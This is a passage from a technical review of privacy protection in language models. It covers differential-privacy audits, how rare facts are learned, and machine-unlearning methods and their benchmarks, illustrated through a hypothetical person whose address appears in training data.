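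Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for contact details for common first names. Two answers matched real people they could find online. They accept that this isn't evidence of memorization. A model can describe a real person by chance when the name is this common, and the team had no count of how often that happens.

### Audits

An audit tests a privacy claim by attacking the model. Suppose a company claims an epsilon of 2. Before training, it tosses a coin for each of several thousand test records to decide whether to include it, and afterwards an auditor guesses which ones went in. If the claim is true, and setting delta aside, the auditor can expect to be right at most

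$$\frac{e^{2}}{1+e^{2}}\approx 88\%$$

of the time. An auditor who is right 95% of the time has shown that epsilon is at least about 2.9, allowing for some statistical error, so the company's claim is false. An auditor who is right 55% of the time has shown very little, because someone with a better attack might do much better. Audits can therefore disprove a guarantee but not confirm one.

Planting test records is impractical once a large model has finished training. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, instead use random strings already in the training data, such as hashes and shortened web addresses. Because the rules for making these strings are public, an auditor can generate any number of new ones and rank the real one among them, as with the digits in Maria's address. The Pile and Dolma, another public training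 collection, each contain tens of thousands of such strings, so auditors can use the method without retraining the model.

Mitchell and colleagues instead plant text written by a language model with its randomness turned up, so that the text resembles an email but is unusual enough to leave a trace. They fine-tuned models on the Enron emails with 3,000 of these texts mixed in, then compared those texts with 3,000 they had left out. Since the texts aren't about real people, an auditor can insert them many times to see what happens to a secret that several people have written about. Maria's situation calls for this kind of test, although Mitchell and colleagues mostly studied models without differential privacy.

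Audits often find much less leakage than the guarantee allows. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited an image classifier trained with an epsilon of 10. Over 15 training runs, two versions of its method gave average lower bounds on epsilon of 0.72 and 0.98, with large differences between runs. With an epsilon of 1, a 1% belief could rise to less than 3%, while with an epsilon of 10 it could rise to more than 99%. The model may have been far more private than guaranteed, or the attacks may have been weak. When the guaranteed epsilon was 1, the audits detected almost no leakage, so they could not have distinguished a sound guarantee from a slightly faulty one.

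### Rare facts about people and rare useful facts

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, says that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many. This helps Maria if only one newsletter mentions her, but the model can probably supply her address if it appears at the bottom of 500 pages. The same limit applies to facts that nobody needs to protect. If one sequence gives a dentist's address and another describes a rare side effect of a drug, DP-SGD clips both gradients to the same maximum length and adds the same noise.

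VaultGemma's test scores fit this. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy. On SIQA, which tests common sense about social situations, it scored 46.2, compared with 49.3. The models differ in other ways too, so these gaps don't precisely measure the effect of differential privacy. Still, a larger drop on TriviaQA makes sense, because many trivia answers don't draw on patterns that recur throughout the training data, as common sense does.

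Ramesh and colleagues measured how often a fact has to appear before a model learns it. They invented facts about fictional places, such as their capitals and founders, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.5.

| Epsilon | Repetitions per pass needed by pretrained GPT-2 |
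|---|---|
| No noise | 1 |
| 1,311 | 7 or 30 (the paper gives both) |
| 30 | 60 |
| 13 or less | Not learned at 60 |

A version of GPT-2 that started from random parameters needed 30 repetitions at an epsilon of 1,311 and learned nothing under any stricter budget.

The last row shows again that the guarantee's upper limit is not a prediction of what the model will learn. With 60 copies and an epsilon of 13, the exponent in the group limit is about 800, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Yet the model failed to learn the fact after seeing it 900 times.

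These counts are not thresholds for a large model. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, or 580 sentences per pass, in batches of 64. At that scale, the noise overwhelms even a fact that makes up a tenth of the data. VaultGemma could learn facts with an epsilon of 2 because its batches were about 8,000 times larger. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect: as the budget gets stricter, a fact needs more repetitions, and facts with few mentions disappear first.

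A model that hasn't learned a fact may state something false instead. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles about AI systems that were newer than its pretraining data, then had it write articles on the same subjects. Another model checked each claim against the real article. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims were correct on average. With differential privacy, the figure was 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8, the latter slightly below the 32.9% for GPT-J before any fine-tuning. One of the models trained with differential privacy repeatedly described AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes algorithms, as a first-person shooter. The model trained without it was also wrong, but came closer by placing AlphaEvolve in scientific research.

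The pattern was similar for pretraining. VaultGemma's articles on science topics were 39.5% accurate, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although OpenAI released it before any of the Wikipedia articles existed. Ramesh and colleagues found that differential privacy spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong ones more likely.

The tests used subjects from an encyclopedia, not private people. But if the same thing happens with names, a model trained with differential privacy would be less likely to give Maria's real occupation and more likely to make one up. That is usually an improvement if she is hiding from a stalker, but it would not have helped Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who complained about a crime that a model had invented.

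### Making the person the unit

A developer can choose a person as the privacy unit instead of a sequence. An epsilon of 2 then limits the effect of all the data that person contributed, so the investigator's belief stays below 7% whether there were five sequences or fifty. Sinha and McKenna say this would be better than VaultGemma's approach when it is clear which data belongs to which user.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes two ways to protect all of a user's data. A developer can train with a guarantee for each example, then use the group limit to convert it into a guarantee for each user. This works only if no user has too many examples, so the developer first sets a maximum per user and drops the rest. With up to five examples per user and a target epsilon of 2 for each user, each example would need an epsilon of 0.4, which takes much more noise or much larger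 batches. Alternatively, the developer can use a training algorithm that treats all of a user's data as one unit.

Both approaches protect the people who supplied the data, who may not be the people it describes. Lukas and colleagues describe this as the difference between "by whom" and "about whom". Suppose the clinic where Maria works fine-tunes a model on its staff's emails and counts everything each employee wrote as one unit. If Maria falls ill and five colleagues write to each other about her diagnosis, the diagnosis is in five units, and the guarantee for it is as weak as it was for five sequences. The clinic could treat the five as a group, but it would have to know in advance who belongs to it. Lukas and colleagues add that planning for the largest possible group badly damages the model.

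An email can at least be attributed to its sender, but the sailing newsletter has an editor, a publisher and perhaps forty members named in it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* notes that limiting each person's contribution is more complicated when an example belongs to several people, because removing a page to keep one person under the maximum also changes the totals for everyone else on it.

To use differential privacy to protect people described on web pages, a company would have to find every sequence about each person, including those that misspell the name or give only a job and a town, and distinguish one Maria Lindqvist from another. The same detection problem limits scrubbing. A company that could solve it could also delete her address from those pages directly, which would harm the model's overall performance far less.

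## Whether unlearning removes a person from a model

Deduplication, scrubbing and differential privacy have to happen before or during training. If Maria Lindqvist finds out after a chatbot's release that it has her email address, the company could delete the sailing club's newsletter from its data and train the model again from scratch, but it is unlikely to do that for one person. *UnPII* (Jeon, Kwon and Koo, 2026) reports that training Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, took 184,320 GPU hours. Unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead. In the same paper, twenty steps of unlearning on that model took between 7 and 15 minutes on a single GPU.

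### The model to aim for

Researchers usually define successful unlearning by the model that retraining would have produced. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the part to remove (the forget set), and $\theta_r$ the parameters of a model trained only on the rest. An unlearning method $U$ starts from the trained parameters $\theta$ and succeeds if

$$f_{U(\theta,\,D_f)}\approx f_{\theta_r},$$

where $f$ with a subscript means the behaviour of a model with those parameters.

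This standard protects Maria less than she might expect. Like differential privacy, it allows guesses based on her surname and anything the model could learn from other pages about her. Borkar and colleagues also found that deleting some people's addresses and retraining the model exposed other people's addresses.

The result therefore depends heavily on the forget set. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing listed facts from removing an entity, which means removing everything the model has learned about a person or thing. Maria can list the facts in the newsletter, but nobody can list everything a model has learned about her, so someone has to write a forget set that approximates it and hope that the unlearning extends to the rest.

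### How the methods change a model

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. If the forget set consists of questions $x$ with answers $y$, the software adjusts the model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

which makes the answers less and less probable. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the software can keep pushing until the model writes nonsense. Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, found that gradient ascent alone cut Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight general benchmarks from 64.7 to 33.8. The usual remedy is to train at the same time on a retain set $D_r$, text that the model should still predict well:

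$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

With this second term, the benchmark average was 61.5.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers the probability of the answers, but it eases off as it succeeds. It compares the model being changed with the original, whose probabilities are $P_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

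Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is usually 0.1. The NPO gradient has the same direction as the gradient ascent one, but its size is multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. At the start, $r$ is 1 and the two gradients are equal. Once the answer has become 100,000 times less probable, the NPO gradient is about half the size of the gradient ascent one.

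A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), pairs the true answer to each question with a refusal such as "I don't know" and trains the model to prefer the refusal.

Other methods change the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that text about the target produces activations unlike the original ones, while activations for other text stay roughly the same. The later layers then have no useful information for producing an answer.

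It is also possible to change the parameters by direct arithmetic. To compute a "task vector", a developer trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it has learned the set by heart, and then moves the original the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}}-\theta).$$

If a parameter goes from 0.30 to 0.34 in the copy, its new value with $\alpha=1$ is 0.26.

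Weight editing is more selective. Much of a language model consists of blocks called MLPs, which process each token separately, and editing methods treat a matrix $W$ in each block as a lookup table. A pattern of activations, the key, goes in, and information associated with it comes out. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, add to $W$ the matrix

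$$\Delta=RK_f^{\top}\left(K_rK_r^{\top}+K_fK_f^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_f$ are the keys that prompts about the person produce, and $R$ is the difference between the desired outputs, which lead to an answer like "unknown", and the current ones. $K_r$ holds keys for unrelated text, which Han and colleagues estimated from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts. If Maria's keys did not overlap with these at all, the edit would fully change the outputs for her and leave the others unchanged. The more they overlap, the harder it is to change her outputs without changing the others.

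Finally, a company can leave the parameters as they are and add a hidden instruction to every conversation telling the model not to discuss the person.

### Invented authors

Maini and colleagues built the benchmark TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) in 2024, and most later studies use it. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A tester fine-tunes a model on all of them, then tries to make it forget a few. Because no model had seen these authors before, the tester can also train a reference model without those few and compare the two models to judge whether the unlearning worked.

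TOFU compares the unlearned model with the reference model using a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true one. If the false answers average 0.02 and the true one has 0.10, the ratio is 0.2. A statistical test compares the two models' ratios, and its p-value is called forget quality. A low value means that the models differ detectably. A high value doesn't prove that they match, because a small test, such as one with only 20 questions about an author, can easily miss a real difference.

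Ma and colleagues used TOFU to measure how much unlearning depends on the forget set. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TOFU's fictitious authors, then unlearned one author at a time, using either the 20 original questions and answers or 20 that the model wrote when given the author's name. NPO with a retain set reduced the average probability of the true answers from 0.99 to 0.03 with the original set, but only to 0.51 with the model's own. Forget quality was 0.53 with the original set and 0.09 with the model's.

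Replacing more of the model's own questions with the original ones improved most methods. Having the model write more questions also improved forgetting, but it damaged the model's other abilities under every method except the one that trains it to refuse.

That exception appeared to work very well. After Ma and colleagues trained the model to say it didn't know, its answers shared almost no words with the true ones. Yet it still gave the true answers an average probability of 0.35 and ranked them above false alternatives 52% of the time, down from 66% before the training. A tester who read only the answers would have concluded that the training had removed the author from the model.

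TOFU probably makes unlearning look easier than it is. Ma and colleagues also found that methods remove people added by fine-tuning more easily than people the model learned about in pretraining, and Maria's newsletter was in the pretraining data.

### Real celebrities

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning; Jin et al., 2024) tests unlearning methods on famous people whom models already know from pretraining. It uses fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions, and adversarial prompts that include role play, other languages and questions asked in reverse. It also tests "neighbours", closely related facts that the model should still know after unlearning. The score is the share of the true answer's wording that appears in the model's answer.

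Han and colleagues removed 100 of these people from Llama 3 8B, one at a time, with more than a dozen methods. The table shows a selection.

| Method | Facts about the person (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| Training to refuse | 33.1 | 67.4 |
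| MEMIT (weight editing) | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| EMMET (weight editing) | 29.0 | 79.9 |
| Consistency-aware editing | 15.9 | 72.2 |

Han and colleagues propose consistency-aware editing, which collects facts about the person from Wikidata, rewords them, and computes an edit for each prompt. Separate edits can conflict, so some wordings still elicit the facts. To prevent this, the method penalizes each edit for differing from the average of the others. It removed more than any other parameter-changing method in their table, but scores on neighbouring facts fell by 18.5 points. Its average score for forgetting and retention was 78.1 out of 100, compared with 75.4 for the runner-up, EMMET. On Llama 3.1 8B, it led NPO by less than a point.

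They also checked whether the edits targeted the right part of the model. They interfered with different parts and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. The MLP blocks mattered more than the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. In the middle layers, the effect was strongest at the last token of the person's name. This supports editing MLPs, but it only shows which parts the model uses when answering a question. The fact may also reach the output by other routes.

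The method did worse on questions that avoided the person's name, possibly because it takes its keys from the last token of the name. This is a serious weakness if the questioner has another partial cue. An edit keyed to "Maria Lindqvist" might do little to stop the model from answering questions about the Uppsala dentist who won a certain regatta.

Choi and colleagues focused on the damage to neighbours. Their dataset, ELUDe, has 20 targets, which are people and other subjects from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages, and 144 neighbours, who are people whose pages link to and from a target's. It has about 650 questions per page. Their method, Opt-Out, combines NPO with training on the neighbours and a penalty on how far the parameters move overall. On Llama 3.1 8B, the untouched model scored 45.5 for forgetting, NPO with the same neighbour training scored 82.6, and Opt-Out scored 87.8. Both methods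 scored 46.6 for retention.

The retraining standard is unusable for RWKU and ELUDe because nobody has a copy of Llama trained without data about a given celebrity. Choi and colleagues dropped TOFU's forget quality metric for this reason. Nobody knows how many of the correct answers that remain after unlearning are guesses.

### A family tie that can be worked out

Removing a fact from a model may achieve little if the model still holds other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines deep unlearning as removing a fact so that nobody can deduce it from what remains.

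Suppose a model knows five facts about Maria's family:

- Maria's child is Erik.
- Maria's husband is Anders.
- Erik's father is Anders.
- Maria is a dentist.
- Maria was born in Uppsala.

Suppose a model can output three facts: Maria is Erik's mother, Anders is Maria's husband, and Anders is Erik's father. Maria wants the company to remove the first fact to protect her son. If it removes only that, a stranger can still ask who her husband is and whose father Anders is, then infer that Erik is her son. The inference would be wrong for a stepson, but a stalker would probably make it anyway. To block it, the company must also remove either the marriage or the fact that Anders is Erik's father, so there are two minimal sets of facts to delete.

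Wu and colleagues measure success by recall. If $U$ is the set of facts the method removed and $U^*$ is a minimal set,

$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Another measure, accuracy, is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows. A method that removes only the first fact has a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 3/3. One that removes all three family facts has a recall of 1, but its accuracy falls to 2/3 because it deleted a fact it didn't need to.

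Researchers invented 100 people with 400 family ties and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules of deduction, and fine-tuned four models on the facts. They then tried to remove 55 of the family ties, one at a time, with gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and a fourth method. Gradient ascent could remove a single tie with little other damage. But preventing that tie from being deduced from other facts sometimes meant removing more than ten facts, and no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, with an average accuracy of 0.77 once recall had reached 0.8. Hiding one family tie this way erased nearly a quarter of the other facts the model had learned about these people, or roughly 160 facts.

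Deep unlearning is a stricter goal than matching a retrained model. If separate pages mention Maria's marriage and Erik's father, a model retrained without the page about her child would keep both facts. Those facts also concern Anders and Erik, who may not have asked for their deletion. A company could reasonably refuse deep unlearning for most requests, but it should then tell Maria that her son is still easy to find.

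### Biographies that should have stayed

*Hubble* has the best test of unlearning so far, because its planted texts were in the pretraining data and a twin model was trained without them. The test used the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, and the biographies and book passages that had appeared 256 times in its training data. Half of these texts went into the forget set, and the other half served as near neighbours that the model should still know. Ideally, the unlearned model would match the twin on the forget set and the original model on everything else.

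They tried RMU and Representation Rerouting, both of which disturb activations, and SatImp, which reweights the loss on the forget set. They used general Wikipedia text as the retain set for all three and searched over many settings for each. They scored the book passages by log-likelihood. For the biographies, they gave the model all the text before a missing detail and had it choose the right continuation.

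No method reached the target under any setting, though SatImp came closest. Every method made the model worse at the texts in the forget set, but also damaged the half that should have stayed and lowered scores on a separate test set. The model moved towards the twin that had never seen any of the biographies, as if the methods were erasing biographies of this type instead of the chosen people. Using the neighbours themselves as the retain set should have protected them, but the general pattern was the same, and RMU and Representation Rerouting did worse.

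These biographies share one template, so they may be harder to separate than real web pages. Few private people appear 256 times in the same words. The test also used the fullest kind of cue, so it doesn't show whether someone with only a name could still get an answer. Still, Maria's request would be hard to honour precisely if the methods can't separate two invented people.

*UnPII* treats the same side effect as a benefit. Jeon and colleagues give each piece of personal data a risk score $R$ between 0 and 1, based on how identifying, sensitive or permanent it is, and multiply its loss by $1+R$, so a passport number is weighted more heavily than a job title. One of their three success measures, generalizability, is how much personal data the model forgets about people outside the forget set. That measure suits a company that wants its model to stop giving out anyone's details. For a single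 erasure request, however, forgetting other people's data still raises the score, although the *Hubble* team counted it as damage.

Jeon and colleagues report improvements of up to 11.8% in forgetting, 6.3% in usefulness and 12.4% in generalizability over the same methods without risk scores. When they combined the three measures, the gain was at most 5%. The results come from 1,700 artificial records, and GPT-4o assigned the risk scores. One combination with gradient ascent didn't follow the overall trend.

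### Asking another way

A forget set usually contains only one or two wordings of a fact, but a questioner can use any wording. In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) tested unlearned models with paraphrases, aliases, fill-in-the-blank sentences, reversed questions and questions about related facts. They counted an answer as a leak if it was close enough in meaning to the removed answer.

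Their method, GraphSU, looks for other training examples that could give the fact away. It links examples that mention the same people or values, mean similar things, or push the model's parameters in similar directions. It then spreads a score outwards from the forget set:

$$r\leftarrow(1-\rho)P^{\top}r+\rho s.$$

The vector $s$ marks the examples in the forget set, $P$ sets how strongly each example passes its score to the others, and $\rho$ sets how strongly the scores are pulled back towards $s$. Examples with high scores are also partly unlearned, in proportion to their scores. For Maria, the newsletter would be the starting point, and the race report that gives her address in different words should score highly.

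On TOFU, with GPT-2 Medium, about 93% of the probes still leaked after unlearning only the original examples. GraphSU reduced this to 46.8%. One other method reduced it further, to 38.1%, but left the model barely able to predict ordinary text. GraphSU's largest reduction in any test was 49.5 percentage points, on PISTOL, a benchmark of interconnected facts.

GPT-2 Medium is a tiny model from 2019, although Khan and colleagues also ran tests on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Some of the 46.8% may be wrong answers, since a sentence with the wrong year can be very close in meaning to one with the right year. Even so, it's a lot of leakage for a method meant to stop it. GraphSU needs the training examples themselves, so it suits a company removing its own fine-tuning data better than one removing a few pages from trillions of tokens.

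### Traces inside the model

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) gave unlearned models questions from TOFU and trained a simple classifier to tell which questions belonged to the forget set, using the models' activations instead of their answers. The classifier could do this after every unlearning method they tried.

This alone doesn't prove that anything survived, because the classifier might have been detecting the disturbance that unlearning caused. Goel and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the information in the original model remained after unlearning, which they call residual knowledge. If half the questions come from the forget set, knowing whether a given question is one of them amounts to one bit. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits, NPO 0.26 and RMU 0.08. A model retrained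 without the data had 0.002.

The comparison with a retrained model makes this convincing evidence that the methods fall short of the standard. It is weaker evidence about privacy because, as with membership inference, an auditor who detects Maria's newsletter may still be unable to extract her address from the model. RMU's good result also doesn't reflect the damage to neighbours that the *Hubble* team found, because Goel and colleagues didn't account for the model's remaining usefulness in this comparison.

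Further training can bring unlearned facts back, even when the new text is harmless, and models with more residual knowledge were more prone to this. The correlation between residual knowledge and the return of unlearned facts was 0.60 to 0.71 across the three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a leading membership inference test. Companies often update their models, so a company that removed Maria's address in March would have to test for it again after each later round of training.

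Goel and colleagues suggest using the traces as a safeguard. One classifier reads the original model's activations, another reads the unlearned model's, and each estimates the probability that a question concerns the forget set. If the estimates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the risk score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1+p_2)\,(1-|p_1-p_2|),$$

and the system declines to answer when the score is high. For a question about an invented author whom the method had failed to remove, the estimates were 0.92 and 0.85, giving 0.82. For one it had removed successfully, they were 0.95 and 0.17, giving 0.12. With RMU, the safeguard raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 at little cost. But the company has to keep the original model and run it on every question, and that is the model Maria wanted her address removed from.

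### Suppression or removal

Whether these traces matter depends on who can reach them. Users of a hosted chatbot can send text and read replies, but they can't inspect activations or retrain the model. The company can also limit their attempts, check outputs and fix a leak the same day. The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity is roughly whether anyone could get the information by means they are reasonably likely to use. If nobody can get Maria's address that way, a trace of it left on a server makes little practical difference to her. Suppression is also easier to undo if it goes wrong, and a narrow filter doesn't damage what the model knows about other dentists.

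Goel and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that methods which change only a model's behaviour often won't satisfy the GDPR, and that regulators should be able to inspect a model's internals, much as a security auditor reads source code. Their findings on further training lend some support to this view even for hosted models, because some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the company's filters.

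Instructions in the prompt, the easiest kind of suppression to apply, are also unreliable. On Llama 3.1 8B, Choi and colleagues raised the forgetting score from 45.5 to 64.8 just by telling the model not to answer about the person, with hardly any loss on general benchmarks. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini, the same approach raised it only from 44.9 to 46.6. Han and colleagues' version suppressed facts about the target very well on Llama 3.1 but lowered the score for neighbouring facts from 79.7 to 19.4, so the model was also refusing to talk about many other things.

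For a hosted model, suppression seems good enough if the company tests it with indirect questions and repeated attempts, and tests it again after updates. It isn't enough for a model with public weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove any instruction or filter that hides a person's address, and can train the model further. The address therefore has to be removed from the parameters. No method has yet been shown to do this for a chosen person without harming what the model knows about similar people. Even a perfect method wouldn't change the copies people had already downloaded.

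### Handing over the data to be deleted

Most methods need a forget set, a file that contains the information to remove. Maria would have to send her address, and perhaps her son's name, to a company she already distrusts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, point out that someone could intercept or mishandle this file. The company must also check that the request comes from Maria, since a malicious user could ask it to forget a rival. Even a file that looks harmless could be designed to damage the model or make the forgetting reversible.

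MAGE, a proposed system, needs only a name or a one-line description from the person. It queries the model about the person ten times, identifies which people, places and works come up repeatedly, and queries the model again about each of those. It links the results into a graph and has the model write questions and answers from it, along with a second set about neighbours. For celebrities, this took about 88 rounds of questioning per person.

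Using NPO with MAGE's questions to unlearn eight celebrities from Llama 2 7B reduced the recall score from 0.68 to 0.33. It also reduced the score for neighbouring facts from 0.69 to 0.40. With ELUDe's questions, which come from Wikipedia, the recall score fell to 0.37. On TOFU, MAGE's questions worked much better than those the model wrote when simply asked to, but not as well as the original data.

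Li and colleagues found, surprisingly, that gradient ascent caused about as much forgetting whether none, some or all of the answers in the forget set were correct. They think it matters more that the questions match what the model tends to produce. The training could also be acting mainly on the name, since MAGE writes questions whose answer is the person. That would fit the damage to neighbours, and the method would then be closer to suppressing a name than to deleting facts.

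For a private person, the larger problem is that MAGE finds only what the model produces often. It keeps an item if at least two of the ten answers mention it. If the model produces ml4471@example.com with a probability of 0.00027 per answer, as in the earlier example, MAGE has about a 3 in a million chance of adding the address to the forget set. Yet someone who made 256 attempts would have a 6.7% chance of getting it. WikiMem, which has also been proposed for building forget sets, can detect much fainter links, but only for values that someone supplies.

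So Maria probably has to name the address she wants removed, or at least the page it was on. A company that has kept its training data could then find the newsletter and build the forget set from it, without asking her for any information it doesn't already have. Someone who built a product on a downloaded public model doesn't have the training data to search.
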